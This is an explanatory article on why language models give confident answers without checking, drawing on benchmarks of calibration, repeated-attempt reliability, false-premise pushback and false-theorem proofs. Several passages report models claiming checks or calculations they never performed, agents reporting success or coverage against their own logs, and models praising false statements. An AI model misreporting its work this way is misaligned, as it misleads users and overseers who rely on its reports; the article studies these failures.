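# Why language models favour fluent, confident answers over thorough checking on precision-heavy tasks

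## What answering and checking mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them for precision-heavy tasks, where one wrong or skipped item spoils the result. Examples include reviewing a folder of files, auditing accounts and confirming that a program runs. On such tasks, a model often returns a fluent, confident answer that looks finished even though it never went through the items.

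### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of about a word or part of one. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop. Call the user's input $S_0$ and the model $M$. In each cycle $M$ takes the whole sequence so far and produces one token, which goes on the end (the sign ⊕ means joining):

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The loop runs until the answer is complete. Each cycle can do only a limited amount of computation, and only the tokens pass from one cycle to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds. The person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and can add one word to the board before each reset. They could solve a long problem, but only by writing down intermediate results.

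A model that works this way can still plan. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced computations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and found that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. But the loop has no separate stage that compares the finished answer with a file or an invoice, so any comparison has to happen inside the cycles, in text the model writes on the way to its answer, or in a tool outside the model.

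The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, explains that developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers shape how it answers by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others. The reward may depend on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer passes a test. The model learns to do whatever earns the reward, which can include guessing.

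### Chat reply, reasoning model, agent

In a plain chat reply, the model starts answering at once. Asked whether an invoice is correct, it may begin with "Yes", and any checking behind that answer has to happen in the single cycle that produces that word. The model then writes any explanation as a continuation of text that already contains the verdict.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate work before its final answer, and a setting called reasoning effort governs how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then reinterpreted each clue to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans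 and a candle against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

Writing out its work also lets a model carry out more steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up words and keep a running total of their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn when it answered directly. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

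An agent is a model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as opening files or running code. It can fetch the purchase order for an invoice and have a program do the multiplication. The tool returns text that the model did not generate, so the result can conflict with what the model has written so far. The calls also leave a record that someone else can read, but the agent may answer without making them.

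### Checking, calibration, abstention

Checking, or verification, means comparing an answer or claim with evidence that could show it is wrong. Rereading an answer only to see whether it sounds right is a weak check, because a wrong answer can sound right too.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or they can ask the model how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model's reply is itself more generated text. A model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, the most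 accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing, while two beat the human tester.

Abstention means declining to answer. The obvious form is "I don't know", but *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, also counts a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default. A circuit pushed the model to say that it lacked information, and a feature for familiar names switched that circuit off. When a name was familiar but the model had learned nothing else about the person, the feature could still switch the circuit off, and the model made something up.

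### Why fluent wording is no sign of a check

A model generates the sentence "I checked every line" the same way it generates any other sentence, so the sentence can appear whether or not the model has checked the lines.

Anthropic's tracing work shows how far a model's account of its work can stand from the work. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Given a hard cosine to compute, Claude sometimes stated that it had done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. (Their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, so a missing trace is strong evidence and not quite proof.)

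Reasoning text needs the same caution, because written steps can improve an answer without recording how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues describe this text as the state of a computation, meaning what the next cycle needs to continue. Their example is a program that computes each number in a series from the ones before it: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but they don't show how it did the calculation.

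The tone does not help either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files and three made-up claims about how the research project worked, all with the same confidence. The user caught the made-up claims by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes a less obvious version of the problem. When asked what a document says, a model may write from memory without saying so, and the reader assumes that it consulted the document.

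Readers trust longer answers more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked about 300 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the finding concerns how people judge answers.

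### A 60-line invoice

Suppose a company asks a model to verify a supplier's invoice with 60 lines, each giving an item, a quantity, a unit price and a line total. To check it properly, the model has to compare every line's item, quantity and price with the purchase order and confirm that quantity times price equals the line total. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for checking data that models extract from business documents, adds tests on the whole invoice: the lines should sum to the subtotal, tax and total should reconcile, and the invoice date should come before the due date.

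Now suppose that the model judges each line correctly 99% of the time, and that an error on one line makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 60 verdicts are right is

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

So a model that is 99% accurate on each line gets something wrong on nearly half of such invoices. Sinha and colleagues show that, with accuracy $p$ per step and no corrections, the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. At 99% accuracy, the chance drops below one half at the 69th line.

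Add a check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten. The error rate per line falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a flawless result becomes

$$0.999^{60} \approx 0.94$$

The halfway point moves from 69 lines to 693. This is why a modest check helps so much on a long list, and why a 99% score on single questions is weak evidence of how well a model will do on a long audit.

The arithmetic assumes that the check never overturns a correct verdict, which may not hold. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) had models look for numerical inconsistencies in the financial statements of 43 large US companies, some with planted errors and some clean. Nine of fourteen model runs reported errors in 95–100% of the clean statements; one reported none. If the invoice check also overturned one correct verdict in a hundred, accuracy per line would be 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9891, and the chance of a flawless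 invoice would be about 52%, slightly worse than with no check.

The other simplification is to assume that errors are independent. Real errors cluster. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software calls, GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of its 20-step chains, compared with the 35% expected if errors were independent, though lenient grading of the middle steps explains part of the gap. Compounding can also be overcome. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this by splitting the work into the smallest possible steps, so that errors could be dealt with one step at a time.

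### Four failures behind one sentence

Suppose the model replies, "I have verified all 60 lines and found no discrepancies," but line 47 charges for 12 units and the company ordered 10. The reply is wrong, but a reader can't tell from it what went wrong. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a classification of agent failures, warns that similar symptoms can have different causes, and that using a single label for all of them makes it harder to see what went wrong and how to fix it. At least four different causes could have produced this reply.

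**The model cannot do it.** Perhaps the scan of line 47 is too blurred, or the model cannot match the supplier's part numbers to the company's. Testing it several times on line 47 alone, with the matching part of the order, can show whether this is so. If it fails every time, it needs a better scan, a tool or a stronger model, and telling it to be careful won't help. A mistake somewhere on a long list does not show inability. Most of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested on one addition per turn got the first addition right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Answering "I don't know" does not show inability either. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that had chosen "Unknown" got about 66% of the same questions right when that option was removed, where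 guessing would give 50%.

**It could have checked but did not.** The model compared the first 20 lines with the order, found no problems and wrote its verdict. This failure shows up in coverage, the share of the material that the model opened or read, and can be missed if only the verdict is judged. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with trade documents that a bank must examine before it pays. On the paper's 345 real cases, a rule that approves everything gets 81% of the final decisions right without examining anything. An agent built on a small model never addressed 743 of 2,817 requirements, and for another 179 it reported a check without having retrieved the evidence. The remedy is to require a separate result for each line and to reject any report with lines missing.

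**The model checked the wrong thing.** Suppose the model added up all 60 line totals and found that they matched the total at the bottom. We can see from the record that it read every line. But an invoice that charges for two units too many still adds up. To catch this failure, somebody has to ask what the model compared with what. Fixing it requires specifying the comparison better, since more effort on the same sum would only confirm it again. Choi and colleagues found a similar failure without a language model. Their program executed conditions written by human annotators and skipped no requirement, but it still passed 37 of 86 real discrepancies. It looked for the required words in a field and ignored other words there that changed the meaning.

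**The model had evidence of a gap and did not report it.** The second page of the purchase order was missing, so lines 41 to 60 had nothing to be compared with. The model noted this in its working text, but then wrote that it had verified all 60. The fault is in the report, and it can be found by comparing the report with the record. Software can do some of this comparison. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's claims with the logged results of its tool calls, and so catches claimed calls that never took place and counts that differ from the log. A useful remedy is to require the model to list what it left unchecked, and to test that list against the log. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an account of agents writing mathematical proofs about security software, makes a related distinction between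 a "capability failure", in which the agent cannot finish the proof, and a "trust failure", in which it reports success but the result fails the acceptance checks or breaks the rules of the experiment.

Establishing that a model had evidence of a gap takes care. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures alone do not establish concealment. Their scheme distinguishes evidence that an agent acknowledged, evidence that was in an agent's input but went unmentioned, and evidence that no agent ever saw. Only an acknowledgement shows that the agent had registered the problem. If the model's working text never mentions the missing page of the purchase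 order, the more likely explanation is that the model did not look.

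## Easy questions that models do not get right every time

One attempt at a question can't show whether a model is able to answer it correctly, which we need to know before blaming a wrong answer on a skipped check. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A single answer, right or wrong, could come from a model that gets the question right nine times in ten or from one that gets it right once in ten.

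In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test for this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 short prompts to 18 models, several times each. Most people find the questions easy. One comes with a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam (four). Both are small precision-heavy tasks, since the model has to go through the letters or the mugs one at a time.

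### Choosing questions that trip models

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. They added public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. They assembled 500 trial prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, 20 of which have prompts in the finished test. They then wrote their own new questions, which they call seeds.

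Each seed had to target a single skill. Reviewers had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could do it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The researchers also tried each candidate four times on each of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1) and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. 321 seeds met these conditions.

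The finished test has 136 families of four prompts, each with a seed and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. For every seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so "easy" here means that most people, though not all, get a question right.

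According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the exam's 544 prompts include pictures and the other 228 are text only. The picture prompts fall into 79 families and the text prompts into 57. Thirteen of the text families test whether a model can follow a strict prohibition or formatting rule that goes against its natural output, and another eight require it to manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring what they mean. In these cases, the most fluent continuation may well be wrong. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train models on them.

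### From one attempt to sixteen

The scores differ in how many attempts the model gets and how many of them have to be right. Suppose a model answers a particular prompt correctly with probability $p$, and that its attempts are independent of one another. Its chance of being right on one attempt, called pass@1, is simply $p$. The chance that at least one of four attempts is right is pass@4, and the chance that all four are right is pass^4:

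$$\text{pass@}4 = 1-(1-p)^4 \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^4 = p^4$$

A benchmark averages these scores over its prompts. The family versions extend them to groups of four related prompts. Under family pass^4, which Faisal describes as a clean sweep, the model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four on each prompt. Family pass@4 is the share of families that the model solves at least once.

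If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every attempt at every prompt, it would score as follows.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One attempt at a prompt is right | 97% |
| pass@4 | At least one of four attempts is right | over 99.99% |
| pass^4 | All four attempts are right | 89% |
| family pass@4 | The model solves the family at least once | over 99.99% |
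| family pass^4 | All 16 answers in the family are right | 61% |

Google DeepMind sampled each prompt six times. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six samples is the share of the 15 possible sets of four that contain no error. If five answers are right and one is wrong, only five of the 15 sets contain no error, so the prompt's pass^4 score falls from 100% to about 33%, while its pass@4 stays at 100%.

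### Where the errors fall

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which counts a family only if all four attempts are correct. Their pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single attempts right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, just below the top five's range, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

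Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, and almost all of that spread comes from family pass^4, the stricter measure. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 never fell below 98.5%, so comparing models on that score would show almost no difference between Astra and a model that gets all four answers right in fewer than one family in five.

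The table's 61% comes from assuming that errors are independent:

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

The top five did much better than that, and so did Astra on its own. Astra got 97.8% of answers right. If its errors were independent, it would get every answer right in about 70% of the families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, much as they were in the chains of software calls in *APIFlow-Bench*.

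We can work out how tightly they bunch. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong and missed a clean sweep on 7.6% of families. A swept family contains no errors, so all the errors fall within that 7.6%. The share of wrong answers there is

$$\frac{0.022}{0.076} \approx 0.29$$

which is between four and five out of 16. With independent errors it would be little more than one. Astra is not making occasional slips all over the test. It handles most kinds of easy question reliably and has trouble with a few, amounting to about ten families out of 136.

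Ten families is a small sample for a ranking. A model that gets one variation of a question wrong is also likely to get the others wrong, so the four variations are not independent evidence. Google DeepMind allowed for this by resampling whole families 10,000 times to calculate its margins of error.

A model can get four or five answers in 16 wrong in two ways. It may get each of the four prompts wrong about a quarter of the time, which means it can do the task but does it inconsistently. Or it may always get three of the prompts right and always get the fourth wrong, which means there is a version of the task it can't do. A perfect family pass@4 rules out the second possibility only if each of the four prompts needs its own correct answer. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could fail the same prompt every time and still score 100%. The ordinary pass@4, calculated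 for each prompt, is therefore the better guide. The distinction also matters for catching errors by voting over repeated answers, because voting can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Because errors bunch together, a model that misreads one line of the 60-line invoice has probably misread similar lines, so a reviewer who finds an error should check those lines before moving on.

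### Images and extra reasoning

Mistakes in reading pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, which explains only part of the 73%. Given these proportions, a prompt with a picture produced a wrong answer at least about twice as often as one without.

Kelly and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason before it answered helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because extra reasoning gives the model more text but not a second look at the image. If it has perceived three mugs where there are four, it can reason at length and still be working from three. With a text puzzle, the model has the letters and the rule as tokens, so it can write out each step and check it against them.

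Kelly and colleagues tested the models in a single turn, without web search or code, so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. In ordinary use, an agent could enlarge part of a picture or run a program to count, so the scores may understate what a well-equipped agent can do with a scanned invoice. They are still a good reason to be cautious about uploading the scan to a chat window and asking whether it adds up.

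### Inconsistency and skipped checks

It is reasonable to conclude from the gap that the model can do the task but sometimes gets it wrong, with the reservation about prompts that a model always fails. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to check. A person who counts 40 jelly beans twice may get two different numbers while looking carefully both times. A model may likewise inspect every mug and misperceive one, so counting successes can't tell us whether it checked badly or didn't check at all.

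The results on reasoning offer a better clue, though still an indirect one. When more reasoning fixes an error, the model had the ability but wasn't using enough of it, which is at least close to being able to check and not doing so. When more reasoning makes little difference, as with many of the pictures, the problem looks more like a limit on what the model can perceive. But extra reasoning may improve the first attempt at an answer without adding any check. To establish that a model skipped a check, researchers need a task that records what the model did, such as which files an agent opened.

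The scores also don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because every seed question had to be one that at least one model got wrong. The test leaves out questions that every model in the panel got right on every attempt, and there must be a great many of those.

How strong is this filter? Less than it might seem. Each seed had 20 chances to fail, four with each of five models. Suppose all five models were 97% reliable on some question and their errors were independent. The chance of at least one error would be

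$$1-0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

so nearly half of such questions would pass the filter. It removes questions that models find trivial without selecting only those that models find hard. The panel also consisted of older models than the leaders in the final test, which means that nobody picked the seeds for defeating GPT-6.2 Astra in particular. Comparisons between companies need a little more care. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, and a new model may share weak spots with its predecessors.

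Future versions of the test will probably have the same slant. Google is running a public competition until December 15, 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and expects the winning entries to help shape the test. The competition is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a poor guide to how common they are.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, and a slightly later version scored about the same on questions about neon signs and coffee mugs. Together, the results show that a model can do a day's expert work and still make mistakes on questions a child could answer. They don't show that models find counting mugs as hard as research physics, because scores depend heavily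 on how the questions are selected. *TheoPhysEval* did not reject problems because agents could solve them, and it also let its agents search the literature and write programs.

### The same question on different days

Google DeepMind took its repeated samples under controlled conditions, while Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a test closer to ordinary use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark, describes how staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, or about 70 rounds. They then reviewed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

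The charity judged answers on five criteria. One was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and to different forms of the question. The others were factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, and civic responsibility, which covered balance and avoiding misinformation.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer. This finding is much less precise than a pass^4 score because it doesn't give a rate, and because a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next for reasons other than chance, such as an update to the model or different search results. Still, a user who asks once is exposed to all of these causes and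 has no second answer for comparison.

Asking the same questions repeatedly would not have exposed the more common weaknesses that the report found. Chatbots gave out-of-date information as if it still applied, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot that stated last year's rule on all 70 days would be consistent, and someone would have to look up the current rule to find the error.

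## Requests and texts that contain an error

Google DeepMind and Full Fact asked questions that contained no errors and looked for mistakes in the answers. In everyday use, the mistake is often already in the request. A student might ask for reading on a false claim, or an accountant might ask for a summary of an invoice with a wrong total. The model may well be able to identify the error when asked directly, but it may not mention it when asked for something else. Researchers can measure this difference by putting the same false statement into different requests.

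### One false statement, three requests

For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers made false statements by filling in the wrong options of multiple-choice exam questions. A question that begins "Beijing is the capital of" and offers Japan as an option would give the statement that Beijing is the capital of Japan. Most of the statements are far more technical. The researchers used 179 questions with three wrong options each, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba:

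$$179 \times 3 \times 5 = 2{,}685$$

The correct options gave them 895 true statements for comparison.

Seven models received each statement in three kinds of request. In the first, a user asks whether the statement is true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to it. In the third, a professor asks for academic papers related to it. The student sometimes attributes the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, and the professor sometimes attributes it to their own research, a colleague, a friend or the internet.

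The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five that anyone can download: two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B. None is among the leading models at the end of 2026, and the researchers ran GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort.

The researchers then looked for four kinds of phrase in the replies. They counted two as pushback (explicit refutation, which calls the statement wrong, and indirect pushback, which hedges or hints) and two as affirmation (praise for the statement and confirmation that it is right). Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers, though less well than they agreed with one another, and it had the most trouble with indirect pushback.

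Replies that gave the correct fact without marking it as a correction did not count as pushback, because the annotators lacked the expertise to recognise them reliably. The pushback rates may therefore understate how often replies contained the right information. But a student who doesn't know the subject could easily miss an unmarked correction too.

### The pushback gap

Models generally pushed back less when the user wanted help than when the user wanted a verdict. This difference, which the researchers call the pushback gap, was smaller for the two Qwen 3.5 models than for the other five. Models also challenged the same claim less often when it was attributed to a textbook than when it was attributed to a friend.

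Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to requests for help contained some pushback. Pushback came with praise or confirmation of the false statement in 29.4% of all replies, and without it in about 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies. Most mixed replies began with the praise or confirmation.

Much of the pushback was also vague. One reply in English described a false statement as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A reader could take this to mean that the statement is roughly right and that experts still disagree about the details. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the pushback was only indirect.

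Models miss some false statements even when asked for a verdict, so some of the 34.7% of replies with no pushback are closer to inability than to failing to mention an error the model could have pointed out. The gap isolates the second kind, since the model and the statement stay the same and only the request changes.

Even the gap may overstate how well the models detect false statements, because a model that tends to answer "false" when asked for a verdict will reject many false statements without recognising them as false. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports this tendency in several models that were asked to judge the premises of questions one by one. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false premises but also 69% of the true ones. It did much better on simple general-knowledge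 questions, where it rejected 94% of the false premises and 24% of the true ones.

A model may "know" that a statement is false in the sense that it can say so when asked, or in the sense that it registered the error while preparing its reply. The pushback gap is evidence only of the first. A model that recommends papers on a false claim may never have checked whether the claim was true. Unless its working text mentions the error, it seems to have skipped the check rather than concealed the error.

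### Three words at the start of a reply

The Qwen models' working text suggests that they pushed back more because they checked more. It contained the word "wait" in more than 95% of cases, typically where the model stopped to question the user's statement. The word appeared in 17.6% of Mistral Small 4's working texts, 5.9% of Gemma's and 2.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is weak evidence, though, because the correlation covers only a handful of models.

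The researchers tested the idea more directly by starting the model's reply with an expression of doubt, "Wait a minute", and letting the model continue. On 500 requests for help per model and language, this could make models push back more often, and in English some pushed back as often as they did when asked for a verdict. Praise and hedging became less common but did not always disappear.

The phrase contains no information about astronomy or law, so where it led to a sound correction, the model must already have had the information it needed. These look like cases in which the model could have checked without the phrase but did not. But some of the increase came with false alarms, in which models objected to true statements. The phrase seems both to prompt a check and to make the model more likely to object, whatever the check would show.

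### Whether readers notice

A correction is useful only if the reader takes it in. Replies to requests for help averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. To test how readers responded, the researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five statements, read a model's reply about each one, and rated the statements again. All five statements were false, but the researchers told participants the study was about the quality of the suggested search terms.

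They randomly assigned each person to one kind of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers judged the false statement inaccurate in just 46.7% of their final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%.

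Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly changed ratings significantly in the right direction. The researchers had expected this combination to work worse than either form of pushback alone. Only about 25 people per language saw each of the four kinds of reply, and the Chinese speakers saw a different set of five statements from the others, so this result supports few conclusions about Chinese readers.

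The overall result is harder to dismiss, because most English and German readers still didn't conclude that the statement was false, even though the researchers had picked replies in which the relevant phrases began in the first fifth of the text. The disguised task probably contributed, since people looking for good search terms aren't looking for corrections, but a student who has asked for search terms is in the same position.

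### Theorems that cannot be proved

A model can still suggest useful search terms when the request contains a false statement, but it can't give a valid proof of a false theorem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a collection of mathematics tests that includes one built on such requests, called BrokenArXiv. Its makers take a result from the summary of a recent research paper and alter it so that it is false if the original is true, for example by reversing the direction of an implication. They then ask a model to prove the altered statement. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof.

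The table compares scores on the 87 altered theorems with scores on two tests of mathematical ability. One uses proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the other uses research-level questions with a definite answer.

| Model | Olympiad proofs | Research questions | False theorems handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
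| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

These scores date from May 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Olympiad proofs and 7 points higher on research questions, but 34 points higher on handling false theorems. Better mathematical ability alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain.

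BrokenArXiv can't show how many of the failures were skipped checks. It has no separate question about whether each theorem is true, so a model that claims to have proved a false one may have been unable to see the problem. It also contains only false theorems, so a model that refused to prove anything would score 100%. The Olympiad results rule out blanket refusal as the explanation for GPT-5.5's score.

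Models go along with false statements more often when the problems are harder. *BrokenMath*, a 2025 test by some of the same researchers, altered competition problems instead of research results. The best model at the time, GPT-5, went along with the false statement in 29% of cases, whereas the newer GPT-5.4 failed on 62% of the altered research theorems.

A model's willingness to object also varies with the kind of error. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test that puts 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics to more than 80 models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other company's. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company had accepted at least half of such questions until late 2025, when Claude models began to challenge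 more than 70% of them. One of the three models that graded the answers was a Claude model. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 came last of the five models on false theorems, so being quick to reject an absurd question evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing a reversed implication.

Reasoning makes models slightly better at handling questions that contain false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on questions about health, science and general knowledge in which users assumed false claims with varying degrees of confidence. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than models without reasoning, but they still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. Their answers also still varied with how strongly the user expressed the claim.

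### Writing a language and proofreading it

Models sometimes miss an error even when explicitly asked to find one. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) gave 53 models this task in 30 languages and compared the results with the models' ability to translate.

In the translation test, each model translated English sentences into another language and back. Three judge models then scored how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the test measures meaning more than style. The best result was 0.82, from GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort. Scores averaged around 0.85 for well-resourced European languages.

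For the proofreading test, linguists wrote 100 sentences in each language, half of them with an error. One Finnish sentence, meaning "we were supposed to go to Thailand", uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. The model had to say in one word, yes or no, whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling problems.

Burkert and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. It uses the numbers of errors caught ($TP$), errors missed ($FN$), correct sentences passed ($TN$) and correct sentences wrongly flagged ($FP$):

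$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\times TN-FP\times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78% of the errors and passed 58% of the correct sentences. In a typical set of 100 sentences, it would catch 39 errors, miss 11, pass 29 correct sentences and wrongly flag 21. The formula gives about 0.37 for these counts, close to the model's reported average of 0.36. Of the 53 models, 29 scored no better than chance even at their best settings. On average, models caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 46% of the correct sentences.

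These scores are much lower than the models' scores on ordinary errors, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five trial models had got wrong, and the researchers then chose the hardest of these. On a sample of ordinary errors, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, compared with 0.36 on the difficult sentences, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, compared with 0.18. Current models can therefore find most ordinary mistakes when asked, but they have weaknesses that can't be seen from their fluent writing. GPT-5 models, for example, were among the best translators but did poorly on the difficult grammar sentences.

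Burkert and colleagues suggest that the training text is part of the explanation. Native speakers commonly make many of these errors, so a model has seen them often and may treat them as normal. The exposure that helps it write natural sentences would then also make these errors harder for it to spot.

The one-word answer may have made the task harder for models without reasoning, because it left them no room to work through the grammar. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 at high effort. But reasoning made two other models worse at judging text, lowering Mistral Small 4's score by 0.28 and Grok 4.20's by 0.23, even though it improved their translations.

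### When nobody asked for a check

A model that gives a student search terms without checking the premise has done what the student asked, and the help may still be useful. Someone who believes that sunspots peak every hundred years and searches for "solar cycle" will soon find that the cycle lasts about eleven years. A professor asking for papers on a false claim may be planning to rebut it. An assistant that questioned the premise of every request would be tiresome, especially if its objections were often wrong.

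Wang and colleagues give this last objection some numbers. They examined 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and found that about 13% rested on a false premise. They scored several methods of handling premises from 1 to 5, separately for questions with false premises ($V_F$) and sound ones ($V_T$), and weighted the results accordingly:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

Simply answering the question scored best. The methods that caught more false premises also flagged more true ones, and with this mix of questions, a method must gain nearly seven points on false premises to offset each point it loses on sound questions.

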